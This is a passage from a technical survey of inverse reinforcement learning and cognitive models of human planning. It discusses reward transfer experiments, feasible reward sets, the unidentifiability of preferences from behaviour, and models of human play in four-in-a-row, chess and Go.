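EPIC also uses the rewards for transitions that can't happen in the original environment, since they might become possible in another. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that an exact calculation needs every possible transition and is feasible only in small environments. *STARC* (2023) describes a family of such distances that differ in how they remove shaping, rescale the rewards and measure the remaining difference.

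All these comparisons need a true reward, which nobody has for a human expert. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting a result that several methods or datasets produce. Such agreement is reassuring only if the methods don't share a mistaken assumption about the expert's errors.

### Training again after the dynamics change

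The most direct test is to change the environment, train a new agent on the recovered reward and measure how well it performs under the true reward. Fu and colleagues learned rewards from a simulated ant with four working legs, then shrank and disabled its two front legs so that the old gait no longer worked. They also trained an agent on the true reward in both settings, which shows how much of any failure comes from the altered body being harder to control.

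| What the agent used | Standard ant | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1537.9 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, position only | 1089.3 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, position and action | 1238.6 | Did not move forward |
| GAIL policy, transferred without retraining | 1358.7 | −58.8 |

The AIRL reward that could depend on actions produced about 80% of the expert's return on the standard ant, but it was useless on the disabled one because it rewarded the movements of the old gait. The position-only reward did worse on the standard ant, but it led the disabled ant to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, which the expert never did. It transferred only in part, producing 41% of the return achieved with the true reward.

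Fu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that avoided the difficulty of training a robot. They generated random environments with 16 positions and four actions, where the only reward was 1 for acting in a particular position. The position-only version recovered this reward, and an agent using it behaved optimally after the researchers replaced the dynamics. With the version that included actions, the agent did only slightly better than one acting at random. When the researchers moved a wall in a maze, the rewards that included actions led the agent along its old path, which was now blocked.

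These tasks suited the position-only method. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend on position alone, but their proof assumes that the true reward also depends on position alone. The expert was also a program trained on a known reward, so its behavior did not reflect habits or preferences beyond that reward, as a person's might.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several later methods that approach transfer differently. One keeps a position-based cost separate from the dynamics to cope with noisy demonstrations. Another adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations, rather than just giving high rewards to whatever the expert did.

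A reward that passes a test in one altered environment contains what an agent needs there, but it may fail in another. Villin and colleagues therefore judge a reward by its largest loss across a set of environments. They prove that, with their method of choosing where to collect demonstrations, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments the set contains. In an environment outside the set, some loss can remain no matter how many demonstrations the method collects. In their experiments, the method's rewards transferred better to unseen environments than those of the methods they compared it with.

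### Working with every reward that fits

A method that returns one reward has to choose it from the *feasible set*, which contains every reward consistent with the expert's behaviour. Researchers have increasingly worked with the whole set instead. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older form of this idea, assigns a probability to each possible reward. Gleave and Toyer note that the Bayesian approach had worked only in fairly simple environments.

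Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what an agent should do in a new environment when it has no further information about the expert. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward is optimistic, since it works well only if the choice happens to be right. Preparing for the worst feasible reward can be too cautious and is hard to compute. They prefer to minimise the average loss over all feasible rewards. Because expected return is linear in the reward, the policy that does this is the best policy for the average reward.

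The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli prove that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen the data. They instead limit the size of the values and of the differences between action values, which gives every policy the same weight in the original environment.

With this choice, the average reward for a softmax expert is log π(a | s). This follows because Cao and colleagues showed that, in general, feasible rewards differ only in their evaluation of positions. The permitted evaluations are spread evenly around zero, so they cancel in the average and leave only the logarithm of the policy. For an expert who always picks the best option, the average reward in the positions the expert visited is 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for any other.

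Averaging over everything the expert might want therefore leads back to the copying reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with this reward in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward, so it passes the return test by construction. They then tested the reward on a 10 × 10 grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction. The resulting policies tended to replay the expert's actions. That is reasonable if the actions themselves mattered to the expert but poor if the expert was trying to get somewhere, and the method does not determine which was the case.

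A feasible set can also be built without a good demonstrator. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use records from several people, each with a stated limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. A reward stays in the set only if, judged by that reward, every demonstrator is within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it, and the true reward stays in the set as long as the limits are correct.

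The test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked past the others. The measure was the difference, under the learned reward, between the highest total reward possible and the total earned by the truly best behaviour, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
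| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

No demonstrator was close to optimal, but together they showed every part of the best behaviour. The maximum entropy method still gained almost nothing from the extra demonstrators. It tends to give high rewards to frequent choices, and at any given portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators made the wrong choice. The feasible-set method can learn from the exception, because a reward that made using that portal a serious mistake would put the one demonstrator who used it over their limit.

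This measure cannot rule out a constant reward, which makes all behaviour optimal and so would score a perfect zero. Kim and colleagues recognise that the feasible set includes such rewards, so they select the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a deliberately poor baseline policy. The final reward therefore depends on the choice of baseline as well as on the demonstrations, and they did not test it under changed dynamics.

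The method replaces a theory of how people err with a numerical limit for each person, which researchers must choose. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.1 for everyone on the grid. When the right limits are unknown, they suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. Overly generous limits leave many wrong rewards in the set, but tightening them too far can exclude the true one.

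## Separating an expert's criteria from mistakes and limited look-ahead

Suppose a chess player takes a pawn with a knight and the opponent recaptures. The player may have seen the reply and thought a pawn was worth a knight, which is a fault in the player's criteria, or may value knights as highly as other players do and have missed the reply. An observer who assumes perfect look-ahead has to conclude that the player undervalues knights.

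Softmax choice models allow for random mistakes and make serious ones rare, but people's mistakes are often systematic. A chess player who tends to overlook backward moves will lose knights the same way in game after game, and an observer who assumes softmax choice will mistake these losses for a preference.

If the player always rescues a knight under direct attack in other games, a missed reply becomes the more likely explanation. But this reasoning assumes that people notice an immediate threat more easily than one that arises a move later. That assumption is surely right, but it comes from knowledge of people rather than from the record of moves.

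### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer could infer without such assumptions. They divide a person into a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including skill, biases and oversights. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so p(R) = π. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to find the planner and the reward behind it. The argument runs as follows:

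1. Every reward fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. A record of chess games is therefore compatible with a player who wants to win, a player who wants to lose and a player who wants to arrange the pieces in pretty patterns.
2. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Since applying the planner to the reward yields the policy in one short step, no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
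3. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. One has a reward of zero and a planner that always produces π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and has a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward. The last gives −1 for whatever the person does and has a planner that seeks out the smallest reward. A program needs only a few lines beyond the policy to produce any of them.
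4. Take the sensible pair, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a grandmaster who wants to win from one who wants to lose and is spectacularly bad at it.
5. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify when a person errs and by how much. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person has to include details like these.

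An observer who prefers simple explanations will therefore tend to choose an absurd one. The pair that rewards whatever the person does closely resembles the copying reward. Watching the person in more environments can resolve the ambiguity when the choice rule is known, but it may not help here, because an unrestricted planner can account for any behaviour in any environment. For any policy the observer adopts on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the observed behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

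The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in another order. A sensible account of someone's errors therefore depends on choices that the person's behaviour does not determine. The earlier steps also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair can be written in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not favour the sensible pair either.

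Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, he argued, nobody knows how to extract a reasonable account of what the person wants, because modelling the person's mistakes is hard. A system that only predicts people can treat their mistakes as more behaviour to predict, but one meant to do better than people must distinguish the mistakes from the rest of their behaviour. More accurate prediction doesn't solve this problem, since two models can predict a person's behaviour equally well but classify different actions as mistakes.

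### What modest assumptions can restore

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about what people are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong would let an observer with enough data infer the rest. People must already share such assumptions, because the theorem applies to them too, yet they often agree when they judge one another's aims and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a method that starts with a planner close to softmax choice and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic flaws.

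In chess, assuming that players want to win rules out both the reversed reward and the zero reward. But it does not show whether a player lost a knight because they put a low value on it or because they failed to see a reply. Once winning is the reward, the value a player puts on a knight and the player's failure to see a reply are both part of the planner. Recovering the player's working criteria means separating the two, which requires further assumptions about how people search and what they overlook.

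The process that produces a choice is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money and calculate from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confident manner that his hand is better. These two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Even this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain are not labelled.

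### When the assumed choice rule is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people choose will be somewhat inaccurate, so it matters how much the inaccuracy affects the inferred reward. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and in a 2024 sequel on how sensitive the inferred reward is to such errors.

Some wrong assumptions about how the expert chooses do little harm. Assuming the wrong softmax temperature changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate also show that an observer who wrongly assumes softmax choice can still recover the best behaviour, provided that the expert chooses the best option more often than any other in every position. This holds for a version of softmax choice in which the action values assume the best possible play afterwards. The observer may still misjudge the gaps between options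 and the order of those below the best one.

An error about how much the expert discounts the future is more serious. Suppose an expert can have a payoff of 2 now or 3 one step later, and values anything one step away at half its worth. The later payoff is then worth 1.5 now, so with a temperature of 1 the expert takes the immediate one 62% of the time. An observer who assumes no discounting will infer that the later payoff is worth only 1.5 to the expert even when it arrives. If both payoffs were available at the same time, a system trained on the inferred reward would prefer the 2, while the expert would prefer the 3. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models are generally not robust to a wrong discount or to wrong dynamics.

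Their 2024 paper concludes that very mild errors in the assumed rule can produce very large errors in the reward. Suppose, for example, that a chess player has 30 legal moves, nearly always plays the best one, and picks a move at random 1% of the time. Giving away the queen is 15 temperature units worse than the best move, so under softmax choice it should happen about three times in ten million. The random moves raise this to about one time in 3,000. An observer who ignores them will infer a gap of log(0.99/0.00033), or about 8 units, which is roughly half the true gap. A blunder that is 12 units worse than the best move will also appear to be about 8 units worse, so the observer can't tell which of the two blunders the player considers worse.

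### A model of people playing four-in-a-row

Psychologists deal with such errors by building them into the model. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to do this for a board game. It studies a game like noughts and crosses, played on a 4-by-9 board, in which the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many for players to work everything out, but it is simple enough for researchers to model each person's choices in detail.

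The model scores a position with a weighted sum of patterns, such as two adjacent pieces with room to grow into four, two separated pieces with the same potential, and three pieces with the fourth square empty. Pieces near the centre also count. The player's own patterns add to the score and the opponent's subtract from it, with an adjustment for whose turn it is. Each of the other parts of the model can explain a different kind of mistake.

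| Part of the model | How it works | Mistake it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Set how much each pattern counts | Preferring the worse of two positions |
| Best-first search | Extends the most promising line and stops at random | Missing something further ahead |
| Pruning | Discards moves that score far below the best one | Missing a good move that looks bad at first |
| Overlooked features | Ignores some patterns, chosen at random, for a whole move | Missing a threat in plain view |
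| Noise | Adds a random amount to each score | Choosing differently in similar positions |
| Lapses | Occasionally picks a move at random | Moves unrelated to the position |

Best-first search always explores the move that currently has the highest value. Suppose two candidate moves lead to positions with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first move and scores three replies by the opponent. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, which has a score of 0.3, so the move's value falls from 2.3 to 0.3. The model then explores the second move, which now has the higher value. When the search stops, the model plays the move with the highest value.

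Researchers can use a player's choices to tell poor weights, shallow search and overlooked features apart, because they lead to different kinds of errors. A player with poor weights will misjudge a pattern whether it is already on the board or three moves away. A player who searches too little will handle the pattern well when it is close and badly when it is far off. A player who overlooks features will sometimes miss a threat that they blocked in an almost identical position.

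### Fitting the model and checking it

The researchers fitted the model separately to each participant by searching for the parameters that made that person's moves most probable. They tested it on moves that they had left out of the fitting. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, explain how the ten fitted parameters yield three more stable measures:

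- Planning depth is the average length of the line of play that the fitted model considers best, measured over 5,482 standard positions.
- The feature drop rate is the probability of overlooking a pattern.
- Heuristic quality is the correlation between the scores that a person's weights give to positions and the positions' true values under perfect play.

In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8% of the held-out moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared it with 22 alternatives and found that predicting people's choices required weighted features, search and some way of overlooking things. They also confirmed that the fitting procedure could recover known parameters from simulated players and distinguish search depth from feature weights.

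A further experiment tested whether weights inferred from people's moves also predict judgements they express in other ways. The researchers fitted the model to 40 people's moves against computer opponents, then asked the same people to choose between two given moves and to rate positions directly. The model predicted 58.6% of the choices, where guessing would give 50%, and its predicted ratings had an average correlation of 0.38 with the actual ones. These figures are modest, partly because the researchers had picked difficult positions. But the model made these predictions without being fitted to any ratings, which are a kind of evidence that game records lack.

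The model also predicted behaviour other than choices. It searched longer in positions where people took longer to move, with an average correlation of 0.35. In an eye-tracking experiment with ten people, the squares the model visited during its search resembled those the players looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. These results make it less likely that the search is just a convenient way of fitting moves. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because this evidence depends on the assumption that a long pause or a glance reflects search, though few people would reject it.

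### What changes with practice

In another experiment, 30 people played over five sessions and gained an average of 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Changes in the weights lowered the players' ratings by about 7 points. Planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, even though the players were moving faster by the end, so the extra depth did not come from taking more time.

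If the analysis is right, these players played better without improving their evaluation function. An observer who assumed fixed look-ahead might have attributed their better moves to better criteria. However, among 1,000 mobile app users who had each played at least 100 games, depth again increased and oversights again decreased, but the quality of the weights rose too. The app users had started with worse weights than the laboratory players, which left them more room to improve.

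One direct test only partly supported the measure of depth. When the researchers gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, fitted depth rose with the time available, as it should, but playing strength did not. In the fitted model, this is because players overlooked more features when they had the most time, which is possible but was not obvious in advance.

The absolute depth estimates also need careful interpretation. The model fits people best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves, which is more than players report and more than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and that noise builds up along each line, so the later moves are only a loose plan. People may also use features that the model lacks, and if they came to weight such a feature more heavily, the change could look like deeper planning. The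 main results held in several versions of the model, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out this possibility.

How far ahead a person plans may vary from problem to problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked people to trace a path through all the gems on a grid without crossing any point twice. Some problems could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared the first attempts of 65 people with eight planning programs that differed only in depth. For each group of problems, the best match was the program with the minimum depth those problems required. A model that assigns each person a single depth will therefore miss some of this variation, and may attribute it to something other than depth.

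### How much the planning model leaves unexplained

A model with ten parameters could predict moves fairly well and still lack something important. To find out how much, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on 10.9 million games by 1.2 million users of the mobile app. The networks had no built-in search or features and learned only to predict the next move. The researchers enlarged them until the predictions stopped improving, then used the best network's performance to estimate how predictable people are.

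| | Planning model | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Move-matching accuracy | 34.9% | 41.7% |
| Average loss per move | 2.17 | 1.87 |
| Typical probability of the move played | 11% | 15% |

The typical probability in the last row is exp(−loss). The planning model used one set of parameters for all the users here, so some of the 0.30 gap may come from averaging over people with different weights and depths. The network also had no information about who was playing, but it could respond to the position more flexibly.

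Most positions after the opening occurred only once, so a single surprising move might have been either a slip or a sign of something missing from the model. The network combines information from similar positions, which makes it a better guide. Kuperwajs and colleagues looked for positions where its predictions differed most from the model's and used them to design three additions:

- Users often opened in a corner, especially the upper left one, for no strategic reason. A bias towards the corners improved the predictions slightly.
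- The model often ignored an immediate threat to win by the opponent, which users usually blocked. An added weight for such threats reduced the loss by 0.031.
- Users sometimes built or blocked rows that had no room to become four. Adding these as features brought no further improvement.

The best version recovered only about a tenth of the gap. Some of the rest presumably comes from habits unrelated to evaluating positions, such as the corner opening, but nobody knows how much.

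The missed threats illustrate how hard it can be to separate criteria from search. The original model pruned the blocking moves before exploring them further, because attacking moves elsewhere scored so much higher in the initial evaluation. Kuperwajs and colleagues corrected this by adding a weight, which attributes the blocking moves to the player's criteria. A rule that the search must always check for immediate threats might have produced many of the same moves, but would have attributed them to how people look ahead. Better predictions show that the original model lacked something, but not which of the two explanations is true of the players.

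### Brain damage and unfamiliar games

If evaluation, depth and attention are separate in people, as they are in the model, brain damage might affect one of them and spare the others. Holton and colleagues studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that earlier research had linked to both planning and evaluation. Ten of these patients, eight patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people of similar age each played 40 games.

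The patients with prefrontal damage played worse than both other groups and clearly overlooked more features. They also planned significantly less deeply than the other patients (p = 0.013), but not than the healthy group (p = 0.073). Their weights were not significantly worse than those of either group (p = 0.072 and 0.078).

The evidence for more oversights is fairly strong for a study with so few patients. The damage may also have affected how the patients evaluated positions. The evidence for worse weights is about as strong as the evidence that these patients planned less deeply than healthy people, and a larger study might find both effects or neither.

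People who have never played a game may plan very differently from those with some practice. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented variations on games like four-in-a-row, with different boards and rules for winning. They recorded 9,892 moves from 302 people, who played a selection of 41 games, one round of each. They then compared two models of how people choose moves. One looks a single move ahead and scores each move by how far it advances the player's goal and obstructs the opponent's. The other resembles the four-in-a-row model, searching about five moves ahead with a more elaborate evaluation function.

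The simple model predicted the moves better than the deeper model by 0.51 units of log-likelihood per move, which means it typically gave the move played about 1.7 times the probability. The deeper model was only 0.17 units better than assuming random moves. It often gave high probability to strong moves that a beginner would not think of. When its search found that a loss was certain, it treated all moves as nearly equal, while people still preferred some of them.

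The models differ in their evaluation functions as well as their depth, so the comparison does not prove that beginners look only one move ahead or show how much of the simple model's advantage comes from depth. In a later, exploratory analysis, deeper models did about as well as the simple one towards the end of games, when there were fewer moves to consider. The study does show that a planning model that works for practised players can fail badly for new ones. Fitting weights to beginners' moves while assuming five moves of look-ahead would produce weights that compensate for the wrong assumption.

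### Weakening a chess engine does not make it human

No one has fitted a comparable model to individual chess players with the same success, because chess is too complex. A crude substitute is a strong engine with a limit on how far it looks ahead. If weak players had roughly the same criteria as strong ones and just calculated less, a shallow search should predict their moves better than a deep one.

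McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how well 15 versions of the chess engine Stockfish predicted human players' moves. The versions searched from 1 to 15 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately. The deepest versions were the best or nearly the best predictors at almost every level of player, including weak ones. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The depth-15 version matched the moves of players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100. It was weaker than full-strength Stockfish but played far better than the people whose moves it was predicting.

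Accuracy also did not rise steadily with depth. Stockfish matched 39.1% of moves at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5, and 41.1% at depth 15, each measured at the level where it did best. Shallow search evidently makes an engine err in ways that people do not. Networks trained on human games support this, since the Maia networks trained on players rated 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions, while Stockfish at depths 1 and 15 agreed in only 45%.

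These results are evidence against the idea that weak players choose moves like a strong engine with limited search depth. They do not show that weak players calculate as deeply as strong ones, because Stockfish searches almost every line to its depth limit, whereas people follow a few lines and overlook things. Its evaluation function also differs from any person's. Testing the effect of depth fairly would require varying it within a model that otherwise resembles a human player, as the four-in-a-row studies do.

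### Adding search to a model of human moves

One could instead add search to a network that imitates people. Whether this improves the predictions depends on how much the search can override the network. Search made Maia's predictions worse, but Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022) that search could improve both playing strength and the prediction of human moves in chess and Go, as long as a penalty kept its move choices close to the network's.

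The Allie model, described by Carlson (2026) in *Matilda*, learns to predict a player's move, the result of the game and how long the player will think. It then searches longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer. The search hardly affected its accuracy, so this result gives little evidence either way about how much people's choices depend on calculation.

How well a model appears to imitate a player also depends on the measure. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Alekhine, and then added a search of 100 simulations. Move-matching accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 26.3%, but the average distance between the model's overall mix of moves and positions and the players' also fell, from 0.141 to 0.101, which means the model came closer to them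 on that measure. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may simply have smoothed out the mix. A model that fails to predict nearly three-quarters of a player's moves is still poor evidence about why the player chose them.

Carlson's own system, Matilda, uses search differently. Maia-3 predicts the 16 moves a person is most likely to play, and Stockfish uses search to score them. A small network then learns from human games how much to adjust Maia-3's probabilities based on the scores. It can learn to ignore the scores where people's moves don't reflect them. To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained pairs of systems that were identical except that only one received the scores, and did the same for Go with a Go engine.

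| Players | Reduction in prediction loss from adding search |
|---|---|
| Chess, rated 2800–2900 | 2.3% |
| Chess, rated 2900–3000 | 5.1% |
| Chess, rated above 3000 | 9.6% |
| Go, amateurs of 5–6 dan | −0.1% |
| Go, amateurs of 7 dan and above | 0.0% |
| Go, professionals in 2014–15 | 1.8% |
| Go, professionals in 2025 | 2.2% |

Search helped most in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player avoided that move. Carlson concludes that elite players check a few candidate moves by calculation, and that a network trained only to recognise likely moves cannot do this checking. The finding qualifies a view dating back to de Groot that masters calculate little more than weaker players and are stronger mainly because they recognise good moves.

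The chess results have other possible explanations. Top players study with engines, so they may remember some of the engine's choices. Engine accounts also made up most of the unfiltered data above 3000. Carlson removed all the accounts that Lichess had identified, but any that remained would make engine scores look more useful than they are. The Go results make both explanations less likely, because the professionals of 2014–15 played before strong engines were available and the benefit was about the same for them as for those of 2025.

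The table omits chess players rated below 2800 because Carlson had no engine scores for their blitz games, which make up most of the data. The experiment therefore does not show whether calculation would help to explain most chess players' moves. Even for players rated 2800 or higher, it does not completely separate calculation from criteria, because a Stockfish score reflects both. A player whose moves follow the scores may have calculated the same lines or judged the position well without calculating.

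## Evaluations learned from game results compared with players' choices

A game record contains the result as well as the moves. Many networks that predict human moves learn from both, using a value head like Leela's to predict who will win. Comparing the move predictions with the win predictions seems to offer a way to check whether people choose the moves that are best for them.

### What a value head estimates

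*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example, Allie, which was trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games with both players' ratings as input. For each position, Allie's value head predicts the game's result, scored as 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. It is trained to minimize squared error, so the best prediction is the average result. If players rated 1200 reached a position 100 times, and White won 60 of the games, drew 10 and lost 30, the best prediction would be 0.3, equivalent to an average score of 0.65 points for White. In practice, the network has to pool results from similar positions.

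A value head trained on game results estimates how players of a given strength fare from a position. The training target does not include the players' opinions, so if both think White is lost and White wins anyway, the game counts in White's favour. TD-Gammon learned in a similar way from its own games, whereas the value networks in ChessBench were trained to predict Stockfish's scores.

The average game result from a position also gives a direct estimate of the position's overall value, which an expert's choice frequencies leave undetermined. This is possible because the reward in chess is known.

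Allie's estimates correlated with game results about as well as Stockfish's did, and sometimes better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because Allie is given the players' ratings and Stockfish isn't. Human games are still hard to predict. A small version of Maia-3 correctly predicted a win, draw or loss in 62.8% of positions, according to Monroe and colleagues, while a network of similar size reached 89% on games Leela played against itself.

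### AlphaGo's failure with human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes an early attempt to learn values from human games. The AlphaGo team trained a value network for its program, which plays the board game Go, on human games from the KGS server. The network's mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorised results. Successive positions in a game of Go differ by a single stone and share the same result, so a 200-move game provides 200 examples but only one independent outcome. The network could therefore reduce its training error by memorising who won each game.

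The researchers solved this by training the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo's policy network had played against itself. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. However, the value network now predicted how a position would turn out for the policy network, which had started as a copy of human players and then improved until it beat that copy in more than 80% of games. The same position may turn out differently for a person.

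Human games can be used to learn an evaluation from results. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a single network to predict both the moves and the results of the KGS games, and gave errors about the result a hundredth of the usual weight. The error in predicting results was 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on new ones. Maia-3 also reduces the weight on results, to one tenth.

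The same work compared this network with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, on games between professionals.

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting results |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |

AlphaGo Zero was worse than the network trained on KGS games at predicting professionals' moves, but better at predicting who would win. The comparison is not quite even, because the KGS games were between amateurs, but it still shows that a network can get better at predicting the results of experts' games without getting better at predicting their moves.

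### Measuring the disagreement

If people always chose the move with the best expected result, given how they would play the rest of the game, a cloned policy and a value head trained on their games would agree. The most likely move would also lead to the position with the highest value. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) look for positions where the two disagree and use them to decide when a player needs advice.

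They measure the discrepancy between the action value of a move and the value of the position, both under the player's own policy:

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the player chooses each move. Here is an invented example for a player rated 1200:

| Move | How often the player chooses it | Expected score after it | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
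| Sacrifice a knight to attack | 40% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Develop a piece | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Exchange queens | 10% | 0.70 | +0.20 |

The position is worth 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.50. If the sacrifice wins by force, Stockfish would recommend it, but this player usually mishandles the attack. Exchanging queens leads to a simpler game that the player tends to win.

If an adviser can replace only one move in a game, the best replacement is the move with the highest Q, because Q is defined on the assumption that the player then continues as usual. Narayanan and colleagues call this the Valuemax move.

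Some disagreement is inevitable because the largest discrepancy in a position can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the moves the player ever chooses there are equally good and no other move is better. A player whose choices follow a softmax rule will have a positive discrepancy in almost every position, even if they judge every move perfectly, because they sometimes choose a worse one. The experiments therefore test the narrower question of whether a value head can find moves that would improve people's results.

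### Half a million simulated positions

Narayanan and colleagues trained one network on 256 million positions from human games, with the player's rating as an input. They then took 100,000 positions from games at each of five ratings, from 800 to 2400, and in each position compared the move the person had played, Stockfish's choice and the Valuemax move. They scored each move by having the network's cloned policy play out the rest of the game 64 times, taking both sides at the player's rating.

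The Valuemax move did better than the other two at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's move was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800, but only about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. This is expected, because Stockfish's scores assume excellent play afterwards, and strong players come closer to playing that way.

A second simulation allowed advice throughout the game. For players rated 800, Valuemax's advice beat Stockfish's even when it replaced up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, it did so only when it replaced no more than about 5%. With more frequent advice, Stockfish's was better at every rating, because the player no longer chose most of the later moves.

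### Twenty players and 600 games

The researchers then tested the advice on 20people recruited through chess clubs, rated between 800 and 2400. Detecting the small average differences from the simulation could have taken tens of thousands of games, so they picked 100 positions, 20 at each rating, where the model predicted that the Valuemax move would beat both Stockfish's move and the cloned policy by at least 20 percentage points.

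Each person played 30 games, ten for each kind of move. Each game started just after the move, so the person could not reject the advice, and continued at blitz speed against the cloned policy.

For players rated below 2000, the Valuemax move led to significantly better results than either the human move or Stockfish's (p < 0.001). At the lowest ratings, the differences exceeded 35 points, well above the predicted 20. At the highest ratings, the researchers found no difference between Valuemax and Stockfish, although the model had predicted a gap of at least 20 points.

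The seven players in the top group together played about 70 games with each kind of move. That is enough to make a 20-point advantage doubtful, but a real 10-point advantage could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Where the advantage might come from

Narayanan and colleagues started with a Leela network that had already learned from engine self-play, then trained it further on human games. Some of what its value head gets right may therefore come from its earlier training, which makes it harder to conclude that the results of human games contain better judgement than the players' choices. The earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because for weaker players the Valuemax moves beat those of Stockfish, a far stronger player than the network. Knowledge of strong play alone would not be enough to predict which good positions an 800-rated player will spoil.

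Allie provides a partial check because it learned chess only from human games. Against opponents rated 2500, its cloned policy performed at a rating of 2136, or 2260 when it always played the most probable move at its 2500 setting. With variable-length search, which uses the value head's estimates, Allie performed at 2528. Some of the gain comes from looking ahead, but human results evidently also contain useful information that the cloned policy does not use.

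The simulation is also partly circular, because the value head that picks the Valuemax move and the policy that plays out the game belong to the same network and may share mistakes about which positions are easy to play. The simulation also depends on how faithfully the policy imitates people, and cloned policies tend to play too weakly when imitating the strongest players. Allie's policy roughly matched players rated below 2100 but scored only 11.1% against those above 2400. A policy that plays too weakly after Stockfish's move will make that move look worse for a strong player than it is.

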